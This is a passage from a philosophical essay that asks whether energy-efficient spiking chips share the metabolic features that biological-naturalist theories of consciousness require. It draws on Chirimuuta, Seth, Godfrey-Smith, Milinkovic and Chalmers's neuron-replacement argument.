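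In the digital version, each signal is a protein that the cell keeps at either a high or a low level. Adding two *N*-bit numbers takes 17*N* − 7 of these signals, or 163 for ten bits, and each further bit adds only 17.

Analog addition used less power than digital addition up to a precision of nearly ten bits. At that precision, either method would need about 10 million ATP per second, almost the cell's whole power budget. The crossover would fall to about seven bits if the assumed digital "high" level were 2,000 molecules instead of 20,000, though the digital signals would then be less reliable.

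These results support Chirimuuta's claim that using a material's own properties saves energy, but only at low or moderate precision. In her 2024 essay, she makes the stronger claim that medium independence is "in principle never the thrifty solution". If digital computation is the clearest case of medium independence, as she says, then Sarpeshkar's high-precision results contradict the stronger claim.

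*Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998), the paper that Chirimuuta cites, proposes that the most efficient computation mixes analog and digital, with the information spread over many wires, rather than relying on analog alone. Sarpeshkar thought it likely that the brain works this way. Laughlin, one of the researchers behind the rodent energy budget, has likewise said in lecture slides that mixing analog and pulsed signals makes brains more efficient.

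In neurons, synaptic currents are graded, while spikes are all-or-nothing, so a small disturbance along an axon usually doesn't alter the message. An efficient brain may therefore include some signals that are insensitive to many details of the material that carries them, because over long distances that insensitivity is worth the energy it takes.

Sarpeshkar's work also casts doubt on the inference that energy-efficient signalling must be tied to one material. Electrons flowing through a transistor at low voltage and molecules flowing through a chemical reaction follow very similar exponential laws. Researchers used this similarity to design gene circuits for the bacterium *E. coli* on the model of transistor circuits. These could compute logarithms and approximate square roots with fewer than three genetic parts, whereas an earlier digital square-root circuit had used 130 pieces of DNA.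 A design that exploited the physics of one material was therefore still efficient in a very different one. Engineers have also gone in the other direction, building analog chips that simulate small networks of chemical reactions at least 100 times faster than desktop computers.

These cases show that a computation can depend on physics without depending on one particular material. They don't show that a whole brain could move to silicon, because a logarithm is far simpler than what a neuron does.

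### The chemistry that spiking chips leave out

Cao argues that neuroscience has found many activities besides spikes that matter to brain function. Nitric oxide, for example, is a gas that diffuses through tissue and affects neurons without crossing a synapse. Astrocytes help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.

ATP supplies the brain's energy, but cells also use it for signaling. Astrocytes use it to pass on waves of calcium that influence nearby neurons. Outside the cell, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which makes neurons less likely to spike and seems to be a main source of the pressure to sleep. Inside neurons, ATP is the raw material for cyclic AMP, a messenger that can change a neuron's response to its next input in less than a second. Chirimuuta quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who calls the line between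 information processing and metabolism "porous".

Chirimuuta takes from Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin the claim that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, with energy-intensive spikes reserved for messages that have to travel far and arrive on time. In the rodent energy budget, chemical signalling inside the receiving cell accounts for less than 2% of the energy used per vesicle, which fits the first half of this claim. But we can't infer from that small share how much of the information processing these reactions do.

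If Chirimuuta is right, the main result of scarce energy is that brains do much of their work in the chemistry of their cells and spike only when they must, and sparse spiking itself is a minor result. Spiking chips copy the brain's energy-intensive spikes and how rarely they occur, but leave out the chemistry. On this view, making a chip's firing rates more like the brain's would not make the chip more brain-like in this respect. Some engineers have experimented with membranes that contain structures like ion channels, but these membranes are not living cells and reproduce little of a cell's internal chemistry.

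The underfed mice partly support this view, because their brains saved energy through chemical changes rather than by spiking less. But those changes affected signalling through a few electrical quantities, which a chip could imitate by adjusting its weights, leak and thresholds. A chemical process may therefore be essential to how a brain does something, even if some descriptions of what the brain does can leave it out.

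Whether a few adjustable numbers can replace the other chemical signals is an open question, and the answer may differ from one signal to the next. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, but she doubts that the whole range of mental states in ordinary life can be reproduced. As a functionalist, she thinks that function is what matters to a mind, but that the brain's functions are so intricate that very few materials could perform them.

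### Is the computation separate from the tissue?

Some philosophers think evidence about brain chemistry is irrelevant to whether thinking is tied to living tissue. According to Chirimuuta's summary, Zoe Drayson argued in 2025 that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how the brain processes information, but that computing means implementing a formal system, which is not tied to any physical property. On this view, computation in neurons is as independent of its physical medium as computation in electronics.

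Gualtiero Piccinini reaches a similar conclusion by contrasting computation with functions such as catching mice. Mousetraps can work in many ways, but they all have to act on mice. A computation doesn't have to act on any particular kind of thing, and it can run in any material with enough distinguishable states that change in the right order. Piccinini argues that spikes fit this description because their rate and timing are what matter. He and Neal Anderson also point to artificial image-recognition networks, which were inspired by the visual cortex and in turn help to explain it.

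In reply to Chirimuuta's 2024 essay, Anderson and Piccinini said she had shown only that the *implementation* of neural computation depends on its medium, as every implementation does. Cells may run a computation efficiently, but this doesn't prevent something else from running it less efficiently. They also objected to her description of a computer's unused physical properties as wasted, since many support the computation without representing anything.

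Part of the dispute is about words. Williams (2025), in *Two senses of medium independence*, distinguishes abstract mathematical objects, such as Turing machines, from descriptions that are abstract because they leave out details. A Turing machine is medium independent by definition. A neuroscientist's model of a cortical circuit is abstract because it omits most of the circuit, and having such a model doesn't prove that the circuit implements a mathematical object. Chirimuuta thinks her opponents conflate the two senses. She also rejects Drayson's definition of computation because she thinks some analog computation depends on its medium.

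Anderson and Piccinini have the stronger argument about what is possible in principle, because the energy needed to run a computation in another material doesn't change which computation it is. But that does not answer Chirimuuta's 2026 argument. Chirimuuta allows that brains may implement formal systems, and asks whether anyone could run those systems in something other than cells. Anderson and Piccinini also argue that consciousness involves something non-computational, so a computer simulation of a brain would leave out its conscious aspects.

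### How much detail a model needs

Chirimuuta cites one result that seems to favour her opponents. In 2018 Anton Arkhipov and colleagues simulated a circuit in layer 4 of the visual cortex, and an extremely simplified version of the model performed surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. If simple units can often replace detailed ones, brain function may depend less on the brain's chemistry than the resource argument implies.

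This evidence covers only one circuit's visual responses. A model could match these responses and still fail to learn as the real circuit does, or to change its behaviour with sleep and hunger. It would then meet Chirimuuta's first condition but not her second. But each successful simplification shortens the list of capacities that might require the chemistry, and nobody has yet shown which capacities, if any, will remain on it.

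Living tissue also has to tolerate a lot of molecular change, because cells are always replacing their parts. In a 2018 review that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta herself compared the brain's functional patterns to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it changes. The brain therefore can't need every molecular detail to stay the same, but it might need those details to stay within limits that only a living cell can maintain. So this tolerance doesn't refute the resource argument, though it does suggest that a model can safely leave out much of the chemistry.

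### Infeasible and impossible

Chirimuuta concludes that digital hardware cannot feasibly produce human-like artificial general intelligence, by which she means the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding. She doubts that neuromorphic hardware will change this, and thinks the only feasible route may be synthetic biology, which is unrealistic for now. She does not deny that machines might have an alien form of intelligence, now or in the future.

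"Not feasible" covers very different cases. If a simulation needed a computer the size of a planet, running on all the sun's energy for a billion years, it would be practically impossible. If it needed ten power stations, building it would be a political decision. Chirimuuta does not say where on this scale a sufficiently detailed brain simulation would fall. She observes that simple networks of brain-like size are already too expensive for all but the richest technology companies, and infers that adding realistic chemistry would make them impossible under the laws of nature. That is a large inference to make without an estimate, which she acknowledges further work could supply. The estimate would depend on how much chemical detail cognition requires, which is the point in dispute.

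The distinction matters most for machine minds. If thinking takes too much energy in some material, nobody will build a thinking machine out of it, but that doesn't show that such a machine would have no mind if someone did build it. The view that minds need metabolism implies that the machine would lack something essential however much energy its builders had. The resource argument doesn't support this stronger claim, since its conclusion would change if energy became cheap enough.

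### Mortal computation

Some engineers might accept dependence on a particular piece of hardware in exchange for lower energy use. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving up the separation of software from hardware and called the result mortal computation.

An ordinary computer program runs on any suitable machine, so it isn't lost when one machine fails. This works because manufacturers make digital circuits behave identically, and that reliability uses energy. Hinton proposes letting a network learn on low-power analog hardware whose components all differ slightly. Carver Mead's group had to correct such differences in each pixel of its artificial retina, but Hinton's "mortal computer" would learn to work with them. Its connection strengths would then suit only that device, so copying them to another would be useless. A second device could still learn by imitating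 the first one's outputs.

The proposal follows the same logic as the resource argument, since it gives up portability to save energy by exploiting a material's properties. But the material could be silicon, which would tie the network to one chip rather than to living cells. If the chip's components kept their settings when switched off, the network could go without power for a year and retain what it had learned.

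## What metabolic views of consciousness require of a machine

Metabolic views of consciousness are often called biological naturalism. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) defines this as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. Seth calls a system conscious if it feels like something to be that system.

Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* argues that many claims about biology and consciousness leave open whether a machine could be conscious. It offers one that would settle the question, namely that under the actual laws of nature, anything conscious must have biological states. Other views require something more specific, and what a spiking chip would need depends on which view is right.

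### Having to keep going

In *The Phenomenon of Life*, the philosopher Hans Jonas based his account of mind on the fact that an organism has to act to continue existing. Unlike a stone, which lasts if nothing disturbs it, an organism lasts only by taking in new matter and energy, and for Jonas this need gives it a concern for its own continuation. Seth quotes his line that "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence."

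Efficient coding is at most an effect of an organism's need for energy to stay alive. A bacterium has this need but no neurons, and an animal with wasteful neurons would need food even more urgently. A spiking chip in a drawer, like a stone, needs no energy to stay intact.

Needing energy cannot be enough, though, because nonliving things need it too. A candle flame exists only while it burns fuel. Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a small charge that leaks away, so it loses its contents soon after the power fails. Neither does anything to secure more energy.

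In *Mind in Life*, the philosopher Evan Thompson adds self-production and sense-making. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis for self-production. A cell, for example, makes the molecules of its own membrane, and the membrane holds in the reactions that make those molecules. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which produces cars but not itself. Sense-making is responding to things according to what they mean for one's own survival.

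*Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (Godfrey-Smith, 2016) describes a simple case, the bacterium *E. coli*, which compares the chemicals around it with those it sensed a few seconds earlier. It swims straight on if conditions are improving and tumbles into a new, random direction if they are getting worse. Sugar is good for the bacterium only because its metabolism can use it. A chip could apply the same rule to readings from a sugar sensor, but sugar would be neither good nor bad for the chip.

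This view doesn't require efficient coding either, since a system that coded information wastefully could still make sense of its surroundings. Thompson also doesn't claim that only organisms can feel. *Could all life be sentient* discusses biopsychism, the view that all organisms feel but not all matter does, and deliberately sets aside whether robots could feel too.

### Living activity at a fine grain

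Godfrey-Smith thinks that even *E. coli* has a minimal kind of subjectivity that a digital camera lacks, although both sense and compute. The bacterium controls its own boundary and uses what it senses to keep its metabolism going. He doubts that this is enough for experience, which he thinks also requires richer sensing and action. Animals with these abilities became common about 540 million years ago.

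He emphasises how strangely matter behaves at the scale of metabolism. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times per second. The cell's working parts are too weak to overpower these collisions, so they work by nudging random motion in useful directions. Their activity also changes them. A neuron that receives the same stimulus repeatedly responds a little differently each time, and the brain can use these changes to learn. Engineers design computers to minimise such drift.

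Godfrey-Smith argues that the usual AI systems don't do everything a brain does. He does not argue that silicon would be the wrong material for a machine that did. Described coarsely, a robot and a person may both perceive and learn, even though almost everything that happens inside them differs. His view is therefore a form of functionalism, but he thinks much finer details of function matter than most functionalists suppose.

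By this standard, a sparse code is a coarse feature, because a chip and a cortex can share it even though they have nothing in common below the level of the spike. Brains may use sparse codes because food is limited, but Godfrey-Smith's argument would be just as strong if neurons fired wastefully.

Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith's account fails largely because of the nature and modularization of metabolism. If metabolism is fairly modular, engineers might replace some modules without affecting the mind. Dialysis, for example, does work the kidneys normally do, and patients remain conscious. Metabolism inside neurons is harder to separate from signalling, as the many uses of ATP show, but this doesn't establish that experience needs all of that metabolism.

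### Regulating a living body

Prediction has a larger role in Seth's view. On his account, the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they are wrong. Some of these guesses are about the body itself and serve mainly to control it. For example, the brain predicts a healthy blood pressure and acts until the signals match the prediction. Seth links emotions to this kind of regulation and suggests that the most basic experience may be a shapeless feeling of being alive.

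This comes close to efficient coding, since a brain that transmits mostly prediction errors may need fewer spikes. The network that Ali and colleagues trained on an energy measure learned to predict its input. It would be easy to conclude that Seth requires an energy-saving code, especially as he draws on a theory called the free energy principle. But this free energy is not a fuel. In a standard form it is

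$$F = -\log p(s) + D$$

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability that the system's model assigns to its sensory signals *s*. *D* is never negative and measures how far the system's current guess is from the best guess its model allows. A low *F* means the signals are unsurprising and the guess is good. *F* is measured in units of information rather than joules, so a program could reduce it no matter how much power its computer used.

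Seth thinks prediction matters because it helps a living system maintain itself. An efficient predictive code may help a brain do this, but a chip with the same code has no living body to regulate. A biological naturalist also need not emphasise prediction. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's defence of biological naturalism but thinks his ambitious use of predictive processing is probably a mistake.

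Seth also infers from the brain's energy efficiency that brains cannot keep software separate from hardware, so any computation in them must be mortal in Hinton's sense. The inference is too strong, because all-or-nothing spikes make the message independent of many details of the axon. Even if the inference were sound, Loihi's computation would not be mortal, since an engineer can copy a network's weights from one Loihi chip to another.

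### Computation that cannot leave its material

Energy limits are part of the required property itself in biological computationalism, a view that Borjan Milinkovic developed with Jaan Aru. According to Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, the brain's computation has three special properties:

- It combines discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry.
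- It has no clean division between software and hardware, so changing the physical details changes the computation.
- Limits on energy shape what it represents and how it learns.

If consciousness depends on this kind of computation, a conscious machine would need it but would not have to be made of living cells. Milinkovic allows the computation to be grounded in energy more generally, rather than strictly in metabolism.

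Sparse spiking is one likely effect of the energy limit, and a chip can have it without the other two properties. On Loihi, a unit's running value changes in discrete steps, and the chip's software is separate from its hardware. Analog chips come closer to having them. An experiment that Seth recounts shows that silicon can even tie a computation to its material without any metabolism. The engineer Adrian Thompson used an artificial version of evolution to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the evolved circuits depended on where their components lay relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room.

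Of the five views, this one is therefore the most compatible with conscious machines. It also most needs an explanation of why such computation should be conscious, because an analog circuit could have much of what Milinkovic describes without seeming at all likely to feel anything.

### Why a chip does not inherit metabolism from its code

None of the five views makes an efficient code the thing that a machine needs. Someone might still hope that the code brings the required property with it:

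1. Metabolic dependence matters to consciousness.
2. Metabolic dependence shaped the brain's efficient code.
3. Spiking chips have an efficient code.
4. So spiking chips have what matters to consciousness.

The code that spiking chips use doesn't show that they share the brain's need for food and oxygen. That conclusion infers a cause from one of its effects, like assuming that someone with a tan has been in the sun when they may have used a lotion. Engineers gave the chips this code to save power.

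There is also a gap between the first two premises. If energy shaped the brain's code, it probably did so through scarcity or a limited rate of supply, rather than through metabolic dependence itself. A species that had always had unlimited food, and blood vessels that could deliver enough energy, might have very wasteful neurons and still need to eat to survive.

A defender could drop the appeal to causes and say that only the code itself matters. Chips would then qualify, but metabolism would be unnecessary, so the defender would have to give up the first premise. Efficient codes are also too common to be enough for consciousness. Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most frequent letter in English, but nobody thinks a telegraph has experiences because of this.

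Efficient coding also does not distinguish conscious from unconscious processing within one brain. Godfrey-Smith describes a model by David Milner and Melvyn Goodale in which visual information takes two paths. The ventral stream recognises objects and gives rise to visual experience, while the dorsal stream guides reaching and basic navigation without it. Neurons in both streams presumably work under similar energy limits. If both streams code efficiently, efficiency cannot explain why only one leads to experience.

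Perhaps the code matters as evidence of metabolism. Bayes' rule gives the strength of such evidence:

$$\frac{P(M \mid C)}{P(\text{not } M \mid C)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(C \mid M)}{P(C \mid \text{not } M)}$$

A sparse code is evidence that a system has a metabolism only if such codes are more common in systems with a metabolism than in those without one. Suppose explorers on another planet found unfamiliar objects that gave off electrical pulses, and had reason to think that 90% of living things there pulsed sparsely but only 10% of everything else did. Sparse pulses would then multiply the odds that an object was alive by nine. Among spiking chips, however, nearly all of those without a metabolism have sparse codes, because engineers design them that way. Finding a sparse code in a chip is therefore almost no evidence that it has a metabolism, and it is much easier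 to find out by looking at how the chip works.

A more promising idea is that consciousness depends on the trade-off between energy and information. This would at least exclude a simulation that uses as much energy on silent units as on active ones. But it would include every device that does less when it has less power, such as a weather sensor that sends fewer readings as its battery runs down. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, similarly objects that most of the properties Seth proposes might not be unique to living systems.

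The defender could require the trade-off to shape how the system learns, as Milinkovic does. The network that Calle-Ortiz and colleagues trained to tolerate a changing firing threshold would come close to meeting that condition, and few people would call a fitness tracker conscious. Requiring the system's own survival to depend on the trade-off would exclude the tracker and the weather sensor, but it would also exclude ordinary spiking chips, and the argument would no longer depend on the efficient code.

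### Why copying a symptom does not rule out a mind

Even if a spiking chip copies only a symptom of metabolism, it may still have what matters for consciousness in some other way. To show that it doesn't, one has to show that some metabolic view is true and that the chip cannot get the property that view requires by other means.

The evidence on the second point is good for current chips, but it comes from how engineers build them, not from their sparse codes. Loihi does not replace its own transistors, maintain its own boundary or look for electricity. Other machines might do these things. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth is open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive", and that he allows that life need not be carbon-based. The table applies the five views to three kinds of machine, the last of which is hypothetical.

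| What the view requires | Digital spiking chip | Analog network tied to one device | Artificial system that rebuilds itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas: a need to keep going | No | No, if it keeps its settings without power | Yes |
| Thompson: self-production and sense-making | No | No | Yes, if it also acts to keep itself going |
| Godfrey-Smith: living activity with rich sensing and action | No | No | Possibly |
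| Seth: regulation of a living body | No | No | Possibly |
| Milinkovic: energy-limited computation inseparable from its material | Only in part | Possibly | Possibly |

Whether any metabolic view is true is much less certain. Godfrey-Smith points out that everything that uncontroversially has a mind is alive. The pattern is striking, but these living things are also all animals with nervous systems, and they share a common ancestor, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which of these shared features a mind needs.

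*Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) argues that simulated body regulation is physically different from the biological process but may still perform a similar function, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. Seth replies that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm, because rain depends partly on what water does. A computer that simulates a chess player, by contrast, does play chess. Simulating a brain would be certain to produce consciousness only if consciousness were like chess in this respect, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

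Some of Seth's claims, even if true, would also leave room for conscious machines. For example, he claims that we can understand *human* experience only in light of our nature as living organisms. That could be true even if a machine had experiences of a very different sort, as bats may.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Functionalists argue that metabolism is unnecessary for consciousness. In the best-known version of their argument, developed by the philosopher David Chalmers, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon devices. Each device responds to every input exactly as the original neuron would, so the brain's organisation stays the same and the person behaves as before.

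If silicon cannot support experience, then experience must disappear at some point as silicon replaces a person's neurons. It would be odd for it to vanish when a single neuron is replaced. If it faded gradually instead, the person would at some stage barely see colours yet sincerely describe them as vivid. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe of someone whose thinking is otherwise in order. He concludes that experience would remain throughout, and so depends on organisation rather than material.

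A variant keeps the brain in place and adds a silicon copy that can control the body by radio, with a switch that passes control between the two. If the copy had different experiences, or none, flicking the switch would change the person's experience or turn it on and off. The person would never mention it, because they would think and say the same things under either controller.

Thagard objects that replacements would have to work inside a real brain, which needs space, precise timing and energy. Silicon chips are larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, run at different speeds and need electricity instead of glucose. He compares the proposal with artificial hearts, which replace a far simpler organ than the brain. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik heart in a person in 1982, but decades later such devices still served only as temporary replacements, partly because of problems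 with durability and power supply.

A rough calculation supports him on energy. At 3 microwatts per artificial neuron, the figure for Intel's Pohoiki Springs system, 86 billion of them would use about 260 kilowatts and produce more heat than a head could shed. Chips would have to become enormously more efficient to solve this problem.

The version with the switch avoids most of these problems, however, because the silicon copy can fill a warehouse next to a power station, and a radio signal covers 30 kilometres in a tenth of a millisecond. More generally, Thagard shows that the operation would be extremely difficult, but Chalmers asks what would happen to experience if it succeeded, so the difficulty matters to his question only if it makes success impossible. Seth thinks it may well do so, and that we can learn little about the actual world by imagining things that its laws rule out.

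### What a metabolic theorist can answer

A better reply than Thagard's is that the replacements would not preserve the brain's organisation. Seth's example is that some spikes seem to protect neurons from a build-up of reactive oxygen species, damaging by-products of metabolism. A silicon device has no such by-products. To spike when the original neuron would have, it would have to keep track of damage that was no longer happening.

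Chirimuuta points out that because spikes act through transmitter release, silicon devices in a half-replaced brain would have to release real glutamate to the living neurons next to them and detect the glutamate those neurons released. The devices would also have to respond to nitric oxide, which Seth, following Cao, thinks they could not feasibly detect in enough places.

Godfrey-Smith concludes that the person's inner workings and behaviour would both increasingly differ from the original as the replacement went on. The behaviour might still look similar, but its timing and its variation from one occasion to the next would change. Chalmers's argument assumes that none of this changes. Without that assumption, a loss of experience would no longer be a mysterious change in an otherwise identical person.

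This is a good answer to the claim that experience *must* survive, but it gives much less support to the claim that experience would disappear. Coffee also alters the brain's chemistry and the timing of a person's responses, yet coffee drinkers stay conscious, so a metabolic theorist has to explain which differences matter and why. Godfrey-Smith says only that nothing compels us to think the altered person would have the kind of experience characteristic of human life.

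Part of the disagreement is open to measurement. Seth describes recent methods for testing whether a high-level description of a system is closed, meaning that lower-level details would not improve its predictions. If *Y* is the high-level state and *X* the detailed physical state, the condition is

$$I(Y_{t+1};\, X_t \mid Y_t) = 0$$

A description *Y* is closed if anyone who knows its current state learns nothing more about its next state from *X*. Engineers design computers so that software meets this condition, but neurons' average firing rates probably don't meet it. The underfed mice had the same average rates as the others, but low leptin had changed how their neurons would respond to the next edge. A fuller description, with every spike and a few hormone levels, might come much closer. Tests of closure could show how much a replacement part has to copy to preserve function, although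 they couldn't show that function is enough for experience.

The philosopher Ned Block objects that Chalmers's argument begs the question even if the replacements work perfectly. If experience depends on the material, it would change during the operation, and the person might not notice. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar distinguishes this position from Cao's functionalism, because Block thinks biology contributes something beyond function.

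Block's position is harder to refute, but it has a drawback. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel asks us to picture two systems that learn, converse, cooperate and plan equally well, only one of which is conscious. Consciousness would then make no difference to these abilities, although most people would expect it to play an important role in a mind. It would also be hard to see how natural selection could have favoured consciousness for its own sake, since an animal without it could have done just as well.

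At the other extreme, Pelczar argues that a system with the same inputs and outputs as a human brain would have the same mental life, whatever happened in between. His test case is a computer that controls a human body by looking up each response in an astronomically large set of spreadsheets. On his view, this computer would have a mind even though it has no metabolism and no spikes. Most functionalists disagree, because its internal workings are nothing like a brain's.

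Neural coding is relevant to the more common kind of functionalism, which holds that the detailed processing of neurons matters. A machine that reproduced all of that processing would also reproduce the brain's sparse firing. But sparse firing is a very small part of that processing, and a spiking chip that only recognises handwritten digits can have it too.
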